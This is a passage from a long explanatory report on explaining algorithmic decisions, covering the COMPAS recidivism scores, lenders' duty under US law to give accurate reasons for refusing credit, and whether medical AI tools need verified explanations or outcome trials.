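This explanation is unverified too, and Rudin and colleagues accept that outsiders can't confirm it. They didn't have the answers to any of the 22 questions on work, education and drug use, which they expected to be closely correlated with race. They also found that criminal history had surprisingly little effect on the scores, contrary to what the Wisconsin court had understood from Northpointe's guide. But Northpointe replied that the software counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges.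 When they switched to arrests, the pattern was somewhat clearer.

Northpointe's reply also dismissed the formula in its guide as a "clearly informal description". Rudin and colleagues responded that it was an equation, and that practitioners might reasonably read it as one. If the company is right, the guide that a state supreme court had used to understand the tool was never meant to describe the calculation precisely.

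Rudin and colleagues wrongly stated in their 2018 preprint that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table shows three age bands, and Rudin and colleagues corrected the error in their 2020 version. ProPublica had released its data and code, so anyone could check this claim, whereas outsiders could not check the claims about COMPAS in the same way.

This dispute doesn't affect the count of mistakes, which involves no assumption about how COMPAS uses age but does need accurate data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error had little effect on the rates of mistaken high and low scores. People still disagree about whether unequal rates make a tool unfair. Northpointe used a different definition of fairness,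 and Rudin and colleagues point out that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

The Broward data also cast doubt on the Wisconsin court's assumption that accounting for gender improves accuracy. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Whether accounting for gender improves accuracy therefore depends on which version a court uses and how.

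### Does anyone need a secret model?

A court might accept secrecy if the secret model predicted much better than a simple one. ProPublica's table implies that COMPAS classified 65.4 per cent of defendants correctly when medium and high scores count as predictions of reoffending. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55 per cent of the time, or about 64 per cent at the corrected reoffending rate. The comparison slightly understates COMPAS's value, because a single prediction for everyone cannot distinguish between defendants, but it shows why 65 per cent is unimpressive.

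In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did, and that a simple formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to it. The inputs were age and the number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson had cited similar evidence from a 2014 study, in which four facts about sex, age and arrests predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

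Equivant (formerly Northpointe) objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid had not tested their result on an independent sample. It also objected to their statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, since most of those questions assess what help offenders need and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. COMPAS is therefore simpler than its critics had supposed, which does not strengthen the case for keeping it secret.

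*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) is a more substantial reply. The researchers repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. This is a good reason for judges to keep using statistical prediction rather than intuition. It doesn't justify keeping algorithms secret, because a published two-input formula is also an algorithm.

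Rudin's group has built other simple models, including a rule similar to the short one that Garrett compared with COMPAS. It uses only age, sex and criminal history, and it predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using this rule, but they value the fact that anyone can see what is wrong with it. They also report that interpretable models have matched complicated ones on several datasets, including Broward County's.

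Much of this evidence comes from the same Florida county. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn researchers in *It's COMPASlicated* against treating such datasets as neutral benchmarks without considering how the criminal justice system produces them. A state replacing COMPAS with a short rule would need to validate the rule on its own population, just as Wisconsin needed to validate COMPAS.

### A right to an interpretable model

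Garrett and Rudin argue that criminal defendants should be entitled to AI whose calculations everyone in court can follow, unless the government can justify an alternative. Their argument depends on the accuracy results. If a readable model predicts equally well, the state loses nothing by using one, and the defendant can find and challenge mistakes.

Mistakes are probably common. If clerks entered each answer wrongly 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about three-quarters of 137-question forms and almost a quarter of sets of 26 answers would contain at least one error. With the short rule, Rodríguez could have shown in a minute whether a wrong answer changed the prediction. If Loomis's 12 arrests counted as prior offences, he would have learned that he had crossed the threshold of three and that nothing else affected the prediction. He could then have argued that the arrests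 were old or trivial, and the judge would have known what to discount.

Such a right would also remove most of the need to validate explanations, because the calculation itself would be the explanation. The state would still have to show that its software ran the published rule.

Some object that companies may not invest in risk tools if they have to reveal them. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics already build equally accurate models without charging the courts, and they reported in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent. Northpointe maintained that every agency using its tools already had full access to the scoring process. Defendants don't have that access, and it apparently did little to help Wisconsin, whose lawyer could answer few of the justices' questions.

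The accuracy results could also change, because they come mostly from records of age and past crimes, which give a complicated model little to work with. If richer data gave complicated models an advantage, Garrett and Rudin's presumption would require the government to prove it, which seems reasonable when someone's liberty is at stake. If it did, the court would have to choose between a more accurate forecast and one the defendant can challenge.

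It is also uncertain how much judges would gain from reading a model. In the apartment experiment, people who could see a model's weights were worse at rejecting its bad predictions. A right to an interpretable model therefore helps most if the defence has a lawyer or expert who will look for errors and point them out.

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green raises a deeper objection to all risk scores, arguing that they don't provide objectivity because they leave many choices to people's discretion, such as what counts as reoffending and how high a risk justifies prison. Rudin and colleagues reply that judges who decide without data are less consistent and harder to correct. Both points are fair. With a readable rule, people can at least see the troubling choice to count a 19-year-old man as a future offender because of his age and sex, even if he has no earlier offences.

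## What must a lender show about the reasons it gives?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, and they must be accurate. The law doesn't specify how to test their accuracy, so each lender decides how to find its reasons and how thoroughly to check them. At sentencing, by contrast, nobody has to explain why a defendant received a particular risk score.

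### The duty to give accurate reasons

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending and amended in 1976 to add this requirement. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for it since 2011. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

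The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, they must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of a car.

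The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

When a lender uses both a model and a loan officer to decide on an application, the reasons it gives must come from the stage at which the application was refused. If the applicant passes the model but the officer turns her down, the lender must give the officer's reasons, because even a faithful explanation of the model would not explain the refusal. If the model's score is borderline and the officer refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both.

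A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score based on the applicant's credit report. The lender must then disclose the score and, usually, up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect (CFPB, 2024). These factors explain the score and not the lender's decision, so they can't replace the reasons for refusal.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) describes two purposes of the notices in which lenders give their reasons. Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. A plausible but false reason defeats both purposes.

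### Faithfulness without a named test

A duty to describe the factors that the system actually scored requires a faithful explanation, and Shanklin and colleagues read it that way. A reason that would have justified the refusal doesn't satisfy this duty if the model didn't use it. Under the ISO/IEC standard, by contrast, such a reason counts as an explanation.

The commentary allows lenders to choose among methods of selecting reasons. Its two examples suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either among all applicants or among those who only just passed, and names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

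These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| Credit history | 15 | 33 | 30 |

The applicant is 10 points short on debt and 18 on credit history compared with people who just passed, so a lender giving one reason would name her credit history. She is 22 points short on debt and 15 on credit history compared with all applicants, so the lender would then name her debt. The commentary gives both methods as examples and permits either answer. It also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example, which is a loose condition when the two examples produce different reasons for the same applicant.

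Neither method works directly for a model in which the effect of debt depends on the rest of the file, because such a model assigns no separate points for debt. The lender first has to divide the score among the factors, and the commentary gives no guidance on how to do that.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what remains

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. It added in a note that lenders using post hoc explanations "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which might be impossible for some models. The CFPB didn't say in the note how lenders should validate them.

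A second CFPB circular, from 2023, concerned the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. If a model refused an applicant because of her profession, the bureau thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give, even if the lender believed that her profession affected her future earnings. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

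The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, so the duty to give accurate reasons survived. Regulation B still contains a warning to lenders against ticking the closest reason on a form if it isn't the one they used. But the withdrawal removed the clearest official statement that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations.

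The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) then changed the regulation itself by removing the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The consumer law organisation NCLC objects that it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows claims based on effects alone, although it has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act.

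The 2026 rule left the section on notices unchanged and still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as intentional stand-ins for a protected characteristic. Under the new regulation, an applicant who suspects that her postcode stood in for her ethnicity therefore can't rely on unequal refusal rates alone. She needs to know that the lender used her postcode, and then she needs evidence of why. This makes an accurate notice more important to her, though even one that named her postcode would not prove the lender's intent.

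Outsiders will also have less information for checking lenders' reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, another rule, from May 2026, dropped the requirement that lenders report their reasons for denying small-business loans.

The regulation is more definite about checking predictions than about checking reasons. Lenders that want a scoring system to use age as a predictor must regularly confirm that the system still predicts risk. The commentary in the CFPB's 2026 rule suggests, for example, looking at the delinquency rate in each range of scores. The commentary on notices describes no equivalent way to validate the reasons a lender gives.

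### How a bank can turn a score into reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a detailed procedure for explaining a refusal by comparing the applicant with a profile that the model would approve. The researchers were at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

They work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A default risk of 25 per cent has log-odds of about −1.1, and higher values mean greater risk. If *f* is the model's log-odds, *D* the declined applicant and *A* the approved profile, the procedure divides the gap between them into one contribution *E* for each factor *k*:

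$$f(x^D)-f(x^A)=\sum_k E_k$$

The lender groups closely related inputs, such as several measures of missed payments. It then calculates each group's contribution as a Shapley value, using the approved profile as the only reference case. The lender gives the groups with the largest contributions as its reasons.

Grouping prevents the procedure from evaluating files with contradictory entries, which can happen when it combines one person's number of late accounts with another's overdue balance. It also reduces computation, because five groups need 32 runs of the model instead of the 1,024 needed for ten separate inputs.

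Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten inputs and set it to refuse anyone with a default risk above 25 per cent. They built the approved profile from the 75th percentile of each input, reversing credit age so that a higher value meant a shorter history. The table shows how two refused applicants' gaps divided among five groups of inputs.

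| Group | Applicant with a 29% default risk | Applicant with an 86% default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Past-due accounts | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Utilisation (share of available credit in use) | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant's notice would name her credit history and her inquiries. The second applicant's two largest ungrouped contributions were the number of accounts 30 days late and the amount past due, so a notice with two reasons would have described the same problem twice. With grouping, the second reason is his credit history.

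The reference profile is harder to defend because its default risk was 1.6 per cent, far below the 25 per cent cut-off. The first applicant missed the cut-off by about 0.2 in log-odds, but the procedure divided up the gap of 3.2 between her and the reference profile, roughly fifteen times as much. Her notice therefore mostly explains why she isn't an excellent applicant, rather than why she narrowly failed to qualify.

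Nair and colleagues also discuss other profiles, including the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. That profile would show her the smallest change she needed, but each applicant would have a different reference, which could be hard to explain to customers. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the purpose of a notice is to show her where she fell short of qualifying. One of the commentary's two examples supports this view.

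### Which approved applicants?

Even if the reference is someone close to the cut-off, the lender still has to choose which person to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) tested the effect of choosing different people who had only just passed. Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.

Researchers simulated five sets of credit records, trained a model on each, and had it refuse the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals from each set in two ways. The first compared each refused applicant with 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed. The second used the 50 people the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

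Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of applicants. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew the true risk formula, and using it in place of the trained model changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent. A lender with an accurate model could therefore still give many applicants a different leading reason by changing the comparison group.

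In the most extreme case, the applicant had one seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of their credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53 per cent on average, but only about half of them had missed payments. In the comparison with this group, missed payments contributed 1.87 to the gap and use of credit contributed −0.07. The people most similar to the applicant had all missed payments, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits. In the comparison with them, use of credit contributed 1.14 and missed payments 0.61.

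The calculations were exact in both comparisons, but they don't determine how the reason should be worded. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from credit use could mean a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation.

The same case shows a weakness in the rule that lenders needn't say how a factor counted. When the applicant was compared with randomly chosen people, the age of the credit file made the second-largest contribution, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had designed their simulated population so that, among heavy users of credit, people with newer files were less risky. A notice could accurately give "length of credit history" as a reason, and almost anyone who received it would wrongly conclude that the history was too short.

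### When two factors raise the score together

Even with a fixed reference, a lender has to decide how to treat factors that interact. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Each therefore gets a Shapley share of 2, although correcting either one would remove the full 4.

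| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting utilisation alone would divide the applicant's odds of default by about 55, compared with 20 for the missed payments and 12 for the inquiries.

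Suppose the credit bureau had wrongly reported her utilisation as high, and her score was 3.5 above the cut-off in log-odds. Fixing just one of the problems named in the notice would not have got her the loan. Correcting the bureau's error would have, but nothing in the notice would point her to it.

There is still a good argument for the Shapley ranking. Her score is 9.5 above the approved profile's, but the effects in the last column add up to 13.5 because they include the joint effect twice. Shapley shares include it only once, so they add up to 9.5. If "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest parts of that difference, the Shapley ranking is correct.

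Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would also fail in some cases. In the earlier example, clearing only one of the two defaults leaves the score unchanged, so this ranking would give neither any importance, whereas Shapley values divide their joint effect between them. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. They conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking needs to justify choosing which reasons to disclose by their shares of the gap.

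The regulation doesn't resolve this, because it forbids leaving out a principal reason without defining how important a reason must be to count as one. In this example the lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which the commentary's advice allows. With ten or twenty factors, it would have to leave some out. A sensible safeguard would be to calculate the Shapley shares and then correct each factor separately, which takes only one extra run of the model per factor. If correcting an unnamed factor would have led to approval, the notice should name that factor too.

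### Who checks the reasons?

A lender could learn very little from testing its notices. One measure of faithfulness replaces many combinations of the applicant's factors with the approved profile's values and checks whether the score tends to fall further when more of the named factors are replaced. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weighting of the combinations, the notice that names the factors with the largest Shapley shares always gets the best result among notices of the same length. A lender that chose its reasons by Shapley shares and tested them this way would always conclude that it had chosen well, even for the applicant with the misreported utilisation.

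An independent test has to use a different standard. In 2023, the research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested tools that produce reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues note that this test used other criteria. A vendor that reports a good result should therefore say which criteria it used, and whether they measure how much a factor contributed to the gap or what effect correcting it would have.

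The CFPB shares enforcement of federal consumer finance laws with banking regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and the states, and applicants can bring their own claims under some of these laws. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), for example, a federal appeals court held that a lender did not meet its duty by telling an applicant that his credit references were insufficient.

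A court can often tell from the notice that a reason is vague, but not whether that reason was the actual basis for the decision. To prove that it wasn't, an applicant would need the lender's records or a way to rerun the model on her file.

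## Does medicine need verified explanations, or only proof that a tool works?

Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing why they work. Psychiatrists have given lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Doctors justify such treatments mainly with trials. If patients randomly assigned to a treatment do clearly better than the others, the treatment probably helped them, even if no one knows how. If medicine judged AI tools the same way, a hospital would need evidence that patients do better with the tool, and it would matter much less whether the tool's explanations accurately described how it reached its decisions.

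### Are AI tools like drugs?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that doctors can trust AI tools in the same way they trust drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they trust it because a regulator approved it and other experts scrutinise it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more emphasis on clinical trials, at least for riskier AI devices, and less on explanations. They say post hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which people feel they understand a model after seeing only a simpler imitation of it. They also worry that requiring good explanations would keep accurate but complicated models off the market, especially for images and genetic data.

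They make an exception for scarce resources. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to ration dialysis machines, they would want it to use an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance. A patient refused dialysis is in much the same position as an applicant refused a loan.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how a complex device can fail. They also note that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can become outdated. In their view, hospitals don't have to choose between testing a tool and explaining it, and explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial.

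Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every hospital, an AI tool also has inputs that depend on the local scanners and record-keeping. A good trial result from one hospital may therefore predict performance at another less reliably for an AI tool than for a drug. This is a strong reason to test AI tools in more places, though it adds little to the case for explaining them.

### A heat map over the right part of the lung

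Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can help people examine a model's general behaviour but can't justify an individual diagnosis. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they rely on intuition instead.

Suppose two models each give a patient an 80 per cent chance of pneumonia from the same chest X-ray. Each comes with a heat map that highlights the lower right lung, an area that contains a cloudy patch and is crossed by a heart monitor's wire. Sicker patients are more likely to be on a monitor. A tester edits the image and reruns both models.

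| Image | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Cloudy patch removed | 25% | 78% |
| Wire removed | 79% | 30% |

Model A relies on the patch and model B on the wire, but their maps look the same. Some maps divide the image into only a seven-by-seven grid, so a single bright square can cover both features. A doctor who sees model B's map will probably assume that the model relied on the patch, because she noticed the patch herself.

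Real maps have the same weakness. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, coarse GradCAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, often the lower lungs. Finer maps of the same model also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

Researchers sometimes test heat maps by comparing them with an expert's markings. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study of seven methods and ten conditions in which the maps located disease less well than clinicians did. That is a good reason not to use the maps to find disease, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent what the model relied on, because an accurate map should miss the disease if the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

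Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly affects images. Each input in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who is told that a prediction depended on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense. She still needs to know whether the prediction did depend on them.

A clinician can sometimes check the advice itself, as a loan officer can check whether an employer has closed. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer in Nairobi recalls an AI tool's advice to check a baby's heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

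### Models that recognised the hospital

The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal shortcuts, features that predict a disease in the training data without being signs of it. The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both and from a hospital system in Indiana.

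The network's AUC is the chance that it rates a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions that had supplied its training data, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Someone who ranked patients only by institution, without looking at their X-rays, would have scored 0.861. Within each institution, where that ranking could not help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

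To test whether the network was exploiting the difference, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both had a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from those two institutions and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from the two institutions and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The shortcut made the model look better in the usual test, which uses X-rays from the institutions that supplied the training data, but perform worse elsewhere. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so those scores are imprecise, but the gap in the second comparison is too large to be chance.

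The researchers found this fault by testing the pneumonia model on outside data, not from an explanation of its decisions. They did make heat maps, but for a separate network they had trained to recognise the hospital system. Those maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. The maps suggest that the pneumonia model could have used the token to tell the institutions apart, but they don't show that it did.

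Explanations contributed more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Tests on outside data again revealed the problem, as models lost half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Saliency maps then suggested specific causes, including the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers tested this by swapping the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the patient without COVID-19 and divided them by about 280 for the other. The researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times in each image, and at most four of those swaps had a larger effect.

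DeGrave and colleagues warn that tests on outside data can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at every hospital, for instance, a model could gain accuracy by recognising a patient's sex. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that learned to detect the tubes could do well on old X-rays from any hospital and then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet been treated.

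A trial in emergency departments should expose that fault, but only after the model had failed real patients. A developer who noticed that the saliency maps highlighted tubes could have tested the model beforehand on X-rays without tubes. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, and Rizzo and colleagues oppose deploying any opaque model without a way to explain it, however accurate it is. The shortcut studies support a narrower rule, that developers should use explanations to look for shortcuts and then test what they find. The studies give little reason to show the maps to doctors. In the vignette experiment described earlier, saliency maps did not reliably protect doctors from a biased model.

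### Trials that measured what happened to patients

Few AI tools have the kind of evidence that Babic and colleagues want. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Babic and colleagues say one reason is that developers of most such devices only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

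Such trials are possible, however. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it also helped them detect cancers. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

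The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may not have reduced these cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher, and the result ruled out a larger increase. Screening with AI also detected more of the cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, without more false alarms. This is good evidence for using the tool, although it doesn't show whether the tool reduces deaths.

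An earlier randomised trial did measure deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes how software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients whose doctors could receive warnings had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the software had rated high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

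Evidence from studies without randomisation is weaker, because the groups may differ in other ways. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 1.06 per cent of ward patients had a cardiac arrest when staff used an AI warning system, compared with 2.07 per cent under usual care. Deaths in hospital were 1.70 and 2.74 per cent respectively. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports a similar association for an AI alert that automatically calls an emergency team. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned randomised trial of a cardiac arrest predictor, which should give a more reliable answer.

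These studies test whether a tool helps patients when doctors use it in practice. If the tool displays explanations, a good result doesn't show that they are faithful, or even that they contributed to the result. To test whether they contributed, researchers would have to give some doctors the tool without its explanations.

Outcome trials also take a long time. The Swedish researchers enrolled their last participants in December 2022 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. A drug doesn't change in three years, but a developer may have retrained or replaced an AI model by then, and someone has to decide whether the old result still applies.

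### The US exemption for reviewable advice

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device, which the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals. One condition is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

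The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance whose final version is dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the pneumonia models above would all be devices. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, can't qualify either, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

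For software to qualify, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language its inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In one of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails to qualify partly because clinicians can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

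A list of variables that had *not* influenced the recommendation would presumably fail too. But the guidance doesn't call for evidence that the stated basis is faithful. It suggests that some developers may need usability testing, which tests whether clinicians can use the information, not whether it is true. US lending law doesn't call for evidence of faithfulness either.

The gap matters little for software that matches a patient to a published guideline, as many of the FDA's examples do, because a doctor can read the guideline and check the match. It matters much more if a machine-learning model makes the recommendation and separate software supplies the reasons. A plausible but false explanation could then help a product avoid FDA review, so the agency wouldn't check its reasons or its accuracy before doctors used it.

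### What European law adds

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. Software that informs the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients is a medical device no matter how well it explains its output. The manufacturer must have clinical evidence for it, and an independent body usually has to assess the software before it goes on sale.

Devices that need this independent assessment also count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act of 2024, but its requirements for them won't apply before August 2027. Developers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy found in testing and describe any features that help explain the output. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it, and the developer must help them stay aware of the tendency to trust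 automated advice too much.

None of these duties expressly requires testing whether explanations are faithful. But in Europe an explanation accompanies clinical evidence and outside assessment, whereas in the US it can help a product avoid FDA review. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should make validating outputs central, because it is often more practical than explanation. They add that this must not excuse opacity where explaining a system would be affordable and useful.

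### Explanations in a malpractice case

A US patient who sues a doctor must usually prove that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. An unverified explanation could affect whether the care is judged to have met that standard, and its effect could differ depending on whether the doctor followed the tool.

Suppose a doctor saw a heat map over a cloudy patch, treated the patient for pneumonia and missed a blood clot in the lung. She could show the court the map to explain her decision. The map wouldn't have to be faithful for this purpose, because the issue is how a reasonable doctor would have responded to it. But it would be a weak defence if the manufacturer had warned that the maps were untested. Evidence that the tool was accurate for similar patients, and that she had examined this patient properly, would help her more. If she claimed that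 the map proved what the model had detected, she would need an expert whose testimony met the court's test for scientific evidence.

Suppose a radiologist overruled a tool that had flagged lung cancer, and the patient did have cancer. The patient's lawyer might show the jury the tool's heat map, with a bright spot exactly where the tumour was. The map wouldn't show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, though it would look damning in hindsight. A fairer test would be to give the original scan, without the map, to several radiologists who didn't know the outcome. The result wouldn't depend on whether the model had responded to the tumour or to a nearby wire.

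The map could also help the radiologist. If it had highlighted a label in the corner of the scan, she could argue that she had good reason to distrust the tool. Her distrust might be reasonable even if the model had not used the label, provided she had also read the scan carefully.

*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that possible liability shapes physicians' behaviour, and that they should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an AI tool's output. A doctor worried about a lawsuit might follow a tool with a convincing explanation because ignoring it would be harder to justify later. Untested explanations would then influence treatment even when the doctor doubted them.

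Faithfulness matters most if the patient sues the manufacturer and claims that the model relied on a shortcut. Babic and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations can obscure the source of a mistake, particularly when an investigator has to combine partial explanations of several opaque components. The patient's expert would do better to edit the suspected feature out of the original scan and rerun the model. This is possible only if the hospital kept the scan and someone can still run the same version of the model.

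## How can an affected person contest an explanation?

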